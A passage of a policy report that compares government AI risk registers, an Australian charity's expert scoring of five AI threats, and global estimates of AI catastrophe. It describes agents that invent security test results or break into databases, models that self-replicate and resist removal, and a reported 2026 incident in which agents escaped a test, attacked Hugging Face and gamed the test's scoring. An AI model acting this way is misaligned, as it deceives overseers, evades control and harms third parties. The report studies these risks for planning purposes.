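| Body | Document and date | AI entry | Likelihood given for AI catastrophe | Public or classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | national risk analysis, February 2026 | none among 44 hazards; AI discussed as a trend | no | public |
| United Kingdom | National Risk Register, July 2026 | chronic risk, not on the matrix | no | public, based on a classified assessment |
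| United Kingdom | science department's AI risk register, disclosed February 2026 | includes loss-of-control scenarios | not disclosed | unpublished |
| United States | RAND's assessment under the 2022 Act, 2024 | a chapter | no, "deeply uncertain" | public |
| European Union | Preparedness Union Strategy, March 2025 | none, because it is an action plan and not a list of risks | no | public |

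## An Australian exercise that scored AI threats by the British method

No government assessment described so far gives the public a likelihood for an AI catastrophe. In August 2025 an Australian charity, Good Ancestors, tried to provide one for Australia. It asked 64 experts how likely each of five AI threats was to cause harm there within five years and how severe the harm would be, on scales adapted from the British ones. The median answers would put loss of control in the same square of the British matrix as a pandemic, though that result depends heavily on how the charity framed its questions.

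### The charity and its experts

Greg Sadler, the charity's chief executive, wrote the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* with colleagues Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had just recommended pausing mandatory rules for high-risk AI until officials completed a "gap analysis" of what existing regulators could handle. Australians for AI Safety presented the stress test as an answer to that call in its press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

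Sadler is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign group. The group had earlier rated political parties on whether they backed a national AI safety institute and an AI act, according to its release *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The stress test then recommended an AI act. In a submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, Good Ancestors Policy (2023), as the charity was then called, said it was "dedicated to reducing existential risk". The people who chose the threats and wrote the questions already wanted the policy that the answers were used to support, though this does not make the figures wrong.

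The experts worked in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. The press release says they came from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", but does not explain how the charity recruited them or how many people declined. It quotes three contributors: Justin Olive, head of AI safety at Arcadia Impact; Jamie Freestone, a philosopher at the Australian National University; and Alexander Saeri, who researches AI governance at MIT FutureTech. Saeri also helped to run the survey of 272 experts published as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the two surveys are not wholly independent.

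People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in such a survey. They may also know more about AI than those who ignore the invitation.

### Where the scales differ from the British ones

The charity gave its definitions and results in *Horizon 2* (Good Ancestors, 2025), a submission to the home affairs department. Its scale has the same limits for deaths as the British one and similar limits for cost, since A$20 million is roughly £10 million. But an event that kills 9 to 40 people is "moderate" on the Australian scale, a label the British use for 41 to 200 deaths. The Australian bands count only deaths, other casualties and economic cost, while British assessors score seven kinds of impact.

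The experts rated likelihood in ranges such as "likely or probable", which means 55% or more. The British scale gives everything above 25% its top likelihood score of 5, so four of the five threats would share that score.

A larger difference is that the experts estimated the chance that a threat would cause at least "moderate" harm within five years and, separately, how severe the harm would be if it occurred. British departments write one scenario and score both its likelihood and its impact.

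### The five threats

The table gives the results. Where Good Ancestors published only the share of experts who chose each level, the table shows the range those shares imply for the median.

| Threat | Median likelihood | Rated it 55% or more | Median severity | Chose "significant" or worse | Chose "catastrophic" | Called current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 55% or more | 71% | moderate or lower | 48% | – | 78% |
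| Unauthorised agent actions | 40–50% | 47% | moderate or lower | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 55% or more | 52% | significant or severe | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 40–50% | 33% | severe | 77% | 42% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | catastrophic | 74% | 54% | 93% |

An *unreliable* agent tries to do what its user wants and fails. In the charity's example, someone asks an agent to check that a system is secure, and the agent invents the test results and leaves the system exposed. Experts thought this kind of harm very likely but usually modest. The A$20 million threshold is also low, since a few botched software projects could together cost that much.

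An *unauthorised* action is a competent attempt at something the user did not ask for. For example, a firm might tell an agent to do market research, and the agent might break into a rival's confidential database. Good Ancestors points out that criminal law would be hard to apply in such a case, because the agent commits the act and the user has no guilty intent.

*Open-weight misuse* begins when someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards. The charity cites research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before the safeguards were removed and about 95% afterward. The developer cannot recall or repair copies that other people already have.

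*Access to dangerous capabilities* covers models that help unskilled people attack computers or build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The experts made it their top priority, even though they rated loss of control as more severe. We can't tell from the scores alone which is worse, because the top band for deaths has no upper limit.

*Loss of control* is the least likely of the five threats and the one for which the most experts found existing measures inadequate. In *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), the charity's researchers accepted that existing regulators were managing most AI risks. The medical regulator can deal with AI in medical devices, and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. But no regulator is responsible for general-purpose models, which don't belong to any single industry.

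The experts' assessment of current measures is good evidence that they saw a gap, but much weaker evidence for an AI act, since people can agree that current measures are inadequate without agreeing on how to fix them.

### A worked entry for loss of control

Loss of control is the most useful example because it is the threat with no counterpart in the British register. Each entry begins with a scenario. The charity defines this one as an AI developer losing control of a model that copies itself, improves itself repeatedly or gets past containment. Its example is a model that rewrites its own code until people can no longer understand or control it.

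A planner could not do much with that, because it describes the cause but not the emergency. The charity also describes the consequences, which helps: the system could compromise critical infrastructure, spread across networks and resist efforts to regain control. The scenario in the table below adds invented details of the kind a British department would have to supply. The scores are the Australian medians, converted to the British bands.

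| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario (illustrative) | An AI system copies itself from its developer's computers to rented ones abroad. Hospital and payment systems fail for two weeks while operators remove it. |
| Likelihood | 10–20% over five years, so a score of 4 |
| Impact | more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs, so a score of 5 |
| Uncertainty | 18% of experts put the likelihood at 55% or more, and 26% expected "moderate" harm or less |
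| Existing controls | 93% of experts called them inadequate |
| Lead department | none yet assigned |
| Capabilities needed | means to isolate networks, run hospitals without computers and contact the developer at any hour |

Loss of control scored 4 and 5, which places it alongside the pandemic. The charity's researchers therefore called it "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence" in The Strategist.

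That claim goes too far, because the 10–20% is the chance of an event that kills at least nine people or costs A$20 million, whereas the British pandemic score is for a far larger disaster. To get the chance of a catastrophe, an assessor would have to multiply the 10–20% by the share of such events that become catastrophes, and nobody asked the experts for that share. If half do, the chance is 5–10% and the score stays at 4. If a tenth do, the chance is 1–2% and the score drops to 3.

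The invented scenario has the same weakness because the experts never scored it. A department that wanted to use this entry would have to go back and ask the experts to score the finished text.

### How wording and medians shape the scores

The wording matters most for access to dangerous capabilities, a heading that covers help with both hacking and biological weapons. An expert might reasonably think of a costly cyber attack when judging likelihood and of an engineered disease when judging severity. The combined score would then describe an event the expert does not expect. Separate entries, as in the British register, would avoid this.

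The charity's researchers also wrote that the other AI risks were in "similar ballparks" to attacks on infrastructure or large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The British register of 2026 puts the likelihood of large CBRN attacks below 1% over two years, far below the Australian estimate of 40–50% over five. Part of the gap comes from the low bar for harm in the Australian question, and part from the different periods. At a constant rate, 40–50% over five years is about 18–24% over two, which would be enough to move the threat from the top likelihood band to the one below.

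Some of the published summaries also give severity as deaths or costs *per year*. Many small losses over a year could therefore meet the threshold without any single emergency, and British officials would probably treat such harm as chronic.

Medians hide a good deal of disagreement. For loss of control, 54% of the experts chose "catastrophic", so the median could have dropped if about three of the 64 had chosen a lower band. The likelihood and severity medians may also come from different people. Experts who gave loss of control a high likelihood may have expected a fairly contained incident, while those who feared a catastrophe thought it remote. The plotted point would then represent nobody's opinion. Publishing each expert's pair of answers, without names, would easily settle this.

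Good Ancestors overstated the agreement when it wrote that "expert consensus confirms these threats are likely, severe". The median estimate for loss of control was 10–20%, which does not count as "likely" on the charity's own scale.

### Five years is a long time for AI

The experts were in effect forecasting to the middle of 2030, and 47% of them thought unauthorised agents were likely to cause "moderate" harm within those five years. If the AI agents' breaches of 2026 did A$20 million of damage in Australia, that level of harm occurred after about one year.

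A five-year figure also doesn't show how the risk changes within the period. If the true chance of losing control is 15% over five years, a constant rate would make it about 3% each year. If the danger instead doubles every year, the chance rises from roughly 0.5% in the first year to 8% in the fifth. A government that sees the same score for both cases might think it has plenty of time in the second, or might spend the money too early.

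The five-year period still suits some decisions, such as training specialists or building spare capacity, which take years to produce results. A sensible compromise would be to keep the five-year score, add one for the next twelve months, and repeat the exercise at least annually. Good Ancestors made this easier by offering its scenarios and definitions to regulators and security agencies.

### What the Australian government decided

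The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The plan focuses on economic opportunity and omits the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had proposed earlier, as the Science Media Centre reported in *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*. Ministers chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, the approach that most of the 64 experts had judged inadequate for these threats. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, presented the decision as pragmatic. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* called his picture of AI as an economic opportunity true but incomplete.

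The government can reasonably argue that Australia has little influence over AI development, as ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety* acknowledges. An Australian act could not by itself stop a Californian company from losing control of a model, though it could do more about the agents that Australian firms buy and use. But Australia can plan for emergencies without developers' cooperation, so its limited influence over them is no reason to neglect that planning.

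The campaigners did get a safety institute, but it is advisory and has no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The ADM+S Centre puts its budget at A$29.4 million over four years and compares this with the about A$460 million that Britain allocated to its own institute in the 2025 spending review. Kate Conroy, the philosopher and air force reservist who leads the Australian institute, plans to work on immediate harms as well as frontier risks.

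Other parts of the government have worked on parts of the problem. In April 2026 the government was consulting on broader powers for ministers to direct the owners of critical infrastructure, including a power to restrict a risky supplier's products across a sector. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) supported the change, but warned that a minister could not use the power against a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous. The charity asked for compulsory disclosure by developers and a system for reporting AI incidents and near misses. In August the industry department published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which covers failures among interacting AI agents and ways to control them.

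In 2025, Good Ancestors asked for an AI plan within the government's crisis management framework, separate from the existing cyber plan. It would cover loss of control, widespread agent failures and compromised models, with procedures for containing a model, shutting down agents, warning affected organisations and working with other countries. It is unclear whether ministers have accepted the proposal.

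## Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

Good Ancestors asked 64 people about five threats to one country, while other researchers have asked hundreds of AI specialists, security officials and forecasters about the whole world. The main probability estimates, converted to a five-year period, range from about 1 in 4,000 to more than 1 in 5. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions, since some concern $100 billion in losses and others human extinction. The rest comes from disagreement among respondents, which debate and prize money have done little to reduce.

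### Large-scale harm within five years

Some of the highest estimates come from the MIT-led survey of 272 experts. The researchers used the Delphi method, as Swiss officials do, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts, who came from 37 countries, rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 categories. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things without a price, such as a global collapse of democracy.

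*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives an average expert estimate of 21.5% for the probability of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can deceive people, attack computers or help to build weapons. The average for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks is 21.0%. Both figures assume that governments and companies carry on as they are, and both fall to 12% if they take cost-effective precautions. The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% figure is 17% to 26%. This interval accounts for chance in which experts were asked, but not for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

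Experts gave 18 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The researchers warn against combining these estimates, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a combined figure. An engineered pandemic, for example, could count under both of the top two categories. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one happening would be about 85%.

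They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 9.9% and the median is 1%.

### Loss of control within ten years

The American officials mentioned in the first section, who put the chance of loss of control at 10% or more, were answering a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 security specialists through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

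The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends, so fairly few people gave an answer near the median.

The same respondents thought mass death was much less likely. While 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, only 26% gave that high a chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. These answers are consistent if "outside human control" includes a brief escape that people can end, which Apollo Research would probably classify as a deviation. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published accounts of agents breaking their limits, so someone who took the question literally might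 now answer that AI has already operated outside human control.

### Extinction

The best-known attempt to forecast extinction is a tournament that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar, in a post co-written with the institute, counts 169 forecasters, who deliberated in four stages. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy and expected the two groups to converge, but on most risks they did not.

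In a forecasting tournament, the median expert estimated a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. The MIT-led researchers cite only the 3% figure and attribute it to the tournament's forecasters in general.

Superforecasters have a better general record than the experts, which is a reason to favour their lower figure, but their record on AI is poor. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that then took place, while the experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust their figure less, though faster progress than expected does not necessarily mean more deaths than expected.

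*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports a later, smaller and more intensive study by the institute's researchers. It paired AI specialists who were worried about the technology with sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for a total of 22 people. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved far towards the other. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group 40%. The two groups evidently disagree in part about how soon the danger will arrive.

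Surveys of AI researchers have produced higher estimates than the tournament did. The research group AI Impacts has run such surveys since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues the year before, and it published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% replied, and that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The average estimate was 18.3%.

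The median hides disagreement among the respondents. In an earlier survey with the same question, individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The paper also reports an experiment that put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title matches the median from the latest survey of researchers, but this is hardly independent support, because the models learned from human writing, very likely including reports of such surveys.

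### How definitions move the number

The top category in the MIT-led survey has two thresholds, one financial and one of a million deaths, which represent very different levels of harm. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005, with more than $100 billion of damage, but killed fewer than 2,000 people. The Swiss government counts each death as a loss of CHF 7.4 million. At that rate, a million deaths would equal a loss of CHF 7.4 trillion, and CHF 100 billion would correspond to about 13,500 deaths.

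The researchers first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot because some of the 24 risks already cause more damage than that each year, so experts would have been forecasting something that had already happened. The change left a gap in the scale. A loss of $50 billion, for example, is above the $10 billion limit for "severe" but too small for "catastrophic".

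Each expert gave one figure for the whole category, so there is no way to tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death. An expert on fraud may have imagined a financial crash, while an expert on biological weapons may have imagined a pandemic. A civil protection department needs to know which event the estimate refers to, because it would prepare payment systems for a crash and hospitals for a pandemic. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

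Forecasts can also change a lot when nearly the same event is worded differently. AI Impacts asked some questions about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about when every occupation could be automated. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. These dates are hard to reconcile, since machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. The same respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction may be just as sensitive to phrasing.

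### Converting the horizons

The studies also cover different periods. If the chance of an event over N years is P, and the yearly risk stays the same, its chance over five years is 1 − (1 − P)^(5/N). The tournament ran in 2022, which left about 78 years to the end of 2100:

- Experts: 1 − 0.97^(5/78) = about 0.2%
- Superforecasters: 1 − 0.9962^(5/78) = about 0.02%

The table applies the same conversion to the other estimates and adds the likelihood score that each would get on the British scale.

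| Source | Event | Period | Estimate | Over five years | British score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 5 years | 21.5% (average) | 21.5% | 4 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | 10 years | 33% (median) | 18% | 4 |
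| AI Impacts survey | extinction or similar loss of power | none stated | 10% (median) | about 0.5% if the period were a century | 2 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | extinction | to 2100 | 3% (median) | 0.2% | 1, at the upper edge |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | extinction | to 2100 | 0.38% (median) | 0.02% | 1 |

The experts' unrounded figure is 0.195%, which puts their score just inside the lowest band. If they still gave a 3% probability for the century today, with 74 years left instead of 78, the figure would be 0.206% and the score would rise to 2.

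Personal estimates in the news are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, which at a constant rate is a little over 5% in five years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At a constant rate, that is about 87% over five years under the same condition. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, said about 50% but gave no period, so his figure can't be converted.

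A constant yearly risk is a reasonable assumption for asteroids but a poor one for AI, which changes every few months. The danger depends on what AI systems can do and how widely people use them, and neither is constant. The median respondent in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032. Someone with that view would presumably expect more of the ten-year risk to fall in the later years than in the first few.

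The tournament's superforecasters expected most of the risk to come later in the century, so they did not assume a constant risk either. According to the MIT-led researchers, participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, with superforecasters giving the lower figure. At a constant rate, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would imply about a 0.04% chance of extinction by 2030, four times the chance they gave to the much less extreme catastrophe.

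Timing can therefore change a score as much as the choice of expert does. If the experts' entire 3% probability fell within a single decade, the chance over five of those years would be about 1.5%, which scores 3 on the British scale. A five-year period before that decade would score 1.

### Why the figures are so uncertain

Specialists have no past AI catastrophes to count, and they lack an agreed model like the one engineers have for solar storms. The agent breaches of 2026 might be comparable to small solar storms, but no accepted theory links the number of such breaches to the chance of one that people cannot stop.

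AI systems and the people around them also adapt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators found some 700 agents taking part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and to beat it. If a system can manipulate its own test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Governments also respond to forecasts. If a warning of a 20% risk led to precautions that cut the risk to 12%, and no disaster followed, critics could easily conclude that the warning had been wrong.

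The estimates may also depend on who answers. The MIT-led team recruited some of its experts through a public self-nomination form, and it acknowledges that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried. SMARTmania describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. The organisers reached them through personal contacts and say the group is not representative.

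Survey estimates of the risk could be too high because some sceptics decline on principle to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The estimates could also be too low, since AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

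The low response rate limits what the survey can show. Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question about extinction, 51% put the probability at 10% or more. That is about 760 researchers, too many to dismiss the worry as the view of a few eccentrics, but under 4% of those AI Impacts invited. The figures can't establish that most AI researchers share the worry, because nine in ten of those invited did not reply.

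Smaller surveys give similar results and have the same weakness. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one university answered between 60% and 80%, some researchers thought the risk was low, and others said too little is known to give a figure.

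Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it," in an interview quoted by International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Whether governments should use them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that these estimates rest on personal judgement, and that expressing a judgement as a percentage does not make it evidence. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles an AI takeover closely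 enough to be used this way. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

A forecaster's track record can sometimes make up for a missing theory, as it does in weather forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build such a record for rare events. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk of extinction by then at 3% and one who put it at 0.38% would both look right, since they gave survival a 97% and a 99.6% chance. Someone would need to see roughly a hundred comparable risks play out to tell which forecaster was more accurate.

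They also argue that for a restriction on freedom or income to be legitimate, a democratic state must give the people affected reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained guess by a group of specialists isn't such a reason. This argument is strongest against expensive measures, so a ban on large AI models would need a better justification than a hospital's plan for running without computers would.

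The usual reply is that officials can't avoid using probabilities, even if they don't state them. A minister who spends £100 million to prevent £10 billion of harm is treating that harm as at least 1% likely, and refusing to spend the money implies a lower probability. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people need some way to say how likely a one-off event is, and that a percentage does this better than a phrase such as "a slight chance", which each listener understands differently.

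Governments already use judgements of this sort. British officials turn their views about terrorists' intentions into a percentage, and their list of risks includes a nuclear miscalculation that has no precedent. Past attacks and intelligence reports give them more evidence than anyone has for AI, so the comparison only partly answers the objection.

Defenders of the estimates can also point out that even the low end of the range, the superforecasters' 0.02%, implies an expected loss of about 17,000 British residents over five years, because extinction would kill all 69 million. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the 0.02% is as unfounded as the 20%, and that multiplying an unfounded number by an enormous loss can justify almost anything.

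No single figure is good enough to rank AI against floods or to justify a very costly restriction. The case against collecting the estimates at all is weaker, because they give an official information that a private hunch does not. An official who sees the answers next to the questions learns that specialists disagree by a factor of several hundred about superficially similar events, and that much of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe.

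### When the stated risk is tiny

A very low estimate has a difficulty of its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an analysis can tell people how likely a disaster is only if the analysis is sound. They split the probability of a disaster X in two, with A standing for "the analysis is sound":

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

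Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, and that one in a thousand calculations of this kind contains a serious flaw. If the chance of destruction is one in a thousand when the calculation is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the calculated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so carrying the original calculation to more decimal places would not help.

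Such mistakes do happen. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no significant part in the reaction.

The same reasoning applies to the superforecasters' 0.02%. If there is a 5% chance that their whole way of thinking about AI is wrong, and a 1% chance of extinction over five years in that case, the total risk is about 0.07%. That is more than three times the original estimate, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Under the same assumptions, an estimate of 33% would fall only slightly, to about 31%. The correction matters when the stated risk is much smaller than the chance that the forecaster has misunderstood the problem.

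The 1% does not come from the equation, so someone has to choose it. A person who is free to choose that figure can make any danger look serious, even an absurd one. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust reassurance based on a single tiny probability and to ask for several independent analyses, but it cannot show that the risk from AI is high.

### Planning without a reliable number

The simplest alternative to a single number is a range with a confidence rating. The British register already shows uncertainty as lines on its matrix. An assessor would choose one event, such as an AI system outside human control causing at least £1 billion of damage, then publish the lowest and highest credible estimates of its probability, the reasons for each, and a rating of "low confidence". A range that covers four bands won't help anyone rank risks, but it does stop readers from mistaking an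 average, such as the median of 33%, for a consensus.

Step-by-step models break a catastrophe into events that someone can study separately. Chin's pathway for a biological weapon has four stages, and an assessor might, purely for illustration, give them these probabilities:

- A model has the dangerous knowledge: 50%
- Someone uses it to make an agent: 20%
- They release the agent: 10%
- It kills a large number of people: 10%

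Multiplied together, these four figures give 0.1%. Errors in them multiply too, so the result would be about 0.006% if every figure were halved and 1.6% if every figure were doubled, a more than 250-fold difference. The steps may also be linked, since a group able to make a pathogen is more likely to know how to spread it, and the model leaves out any route that nobody has thought of.

The individual steps in the estimate are more useful than the total probability. Several specialists who responded to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thought that designing a pathogen matters much less than being able to grow, store and spread it. If they are right, AI models that give better laboratory help would be more alarming than models that know more biology. Researchers can test how well a model helps with laboratory work, and a government can control laboratory supplies without knowing the overall probability.

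Governments can plan around the warning signs they would expect to see first, instead of estimating how likely a catastrophe is. For example, a government could decide that if an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and resists removal, officials will convene an emergency group within a day and restrict the model's access to public networks. The American specialists surveyed were evenly split on whether there would be dependable warning before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. They also said that no procedure exists for acting on a warning, which would make even a reliable one useless.

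Indicators are also unlikely to settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to find events before 2030 that would change their minds about extinction. One of the best indicators they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only one point.

Another option is to look for plans that work across many probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed a formal version of this, called robust decision-making. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible.

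In an invented example, a team that can isolate hospital networks and keep wards running on paper costs £40 million over five years. It would save £1 billion in a major cyber attack and £10 billion if an AI system escaped control and disabled hospitals. If the chance of the cyber attack is 5%, the expected saving is £50 million, which exceeds the team's cost even without counting the AI emergency. If the chance of the attack is only 2%, the expected saving falls to £20 million, and the team breaks even if the chance of the AI emergency is just 0.2%.

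Other measures fail this test. Suppose a restriction on AI development would cost £20 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost £1 trillion. The restriction pays for itself only if the chance without it is above 4%. Some specialists' estimates are above 4% and others are below, so this kind of decision requires a judgement about the disputed probability.

Even if people agreed on the probability, they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how high a chance of AI catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of those who answered, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Among the 56 people who gave figures for both the limit and the actual risk, 45% thought the risk already exceeded the limit.

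## Arguments for and against a separate entry for AI catastrophe

A House of Lords committee wanted a short list of very high-consequence risks but did not name any for it, and the philosopher Toby Ord wanted officials assigned to manage AI risk. These are the two best-known British proposals on extreme risks, and neither specifically asked for an AI entry, so much of the case for one comes from people who were arguing for related reforms. The case against comes from ministers, from planners who dislike long lists of hazards, and from critics of the AI industry.

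### What the proposals asked for

The Lords committee took oral evidence from 85 witnesses in 2020 and 2021, some of it on AI. In its report, the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), it concluded that the national assessment was biased against unlikely but severe risks. Assessors then looked only two years ahead, so they gave little attention to anything that would probably take longer. The committee recommended:

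- organising the assessment around the common consequences of emergencies, with a smaller list of risks that have very high consequences or need specialised planning
- adding a second matrix that plots impact against the country's vulnerability
- reassessing risks every year, and fast-changing ones more often, with a 15-year outlook for unlikely, chronic and especially serious risks
- publishing the "Official-Sensitive" version of the assessment, except where this would directly endanger national security

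An AI catastrophe would fit the smaller list, and AI changes fast enough to justify more frequent reviews. But the committee left the choice of risks to officials. The UK's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the report.

In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, Ord (2021) borrowed a structure that banks use. The first line would be eight small units inside departments, including an AI unit of three officials in the business department, at about £260,000 a year. The second would be a Chief Risk Officer with the power to assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. The third would be an independent institute to audit the work. Ord estimated that the whole scheme, including its first projects, would cost £8.26 million a year. He also estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with aims contrary to human ones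 would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet.

*Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, made a broader set of proposals the same year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* recommends it for its costed measures on risk management and AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience turned to AI emergencies in September 2025, and Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises its finding that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. A department writing a worst-case scenario for a separate entry would discover this gap when it asked who could order a company to shut down a model, although the entry would not itself create the powers.

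Later advocates have mostly tried to get ministers to take the danger seriously. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity. He quoted a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about autonomous AI systems that may evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A month later an MP came closer to proposing an entry than Ord or the Lords committee had, by asking whether the next register would include loss of control.

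### The case for an entry

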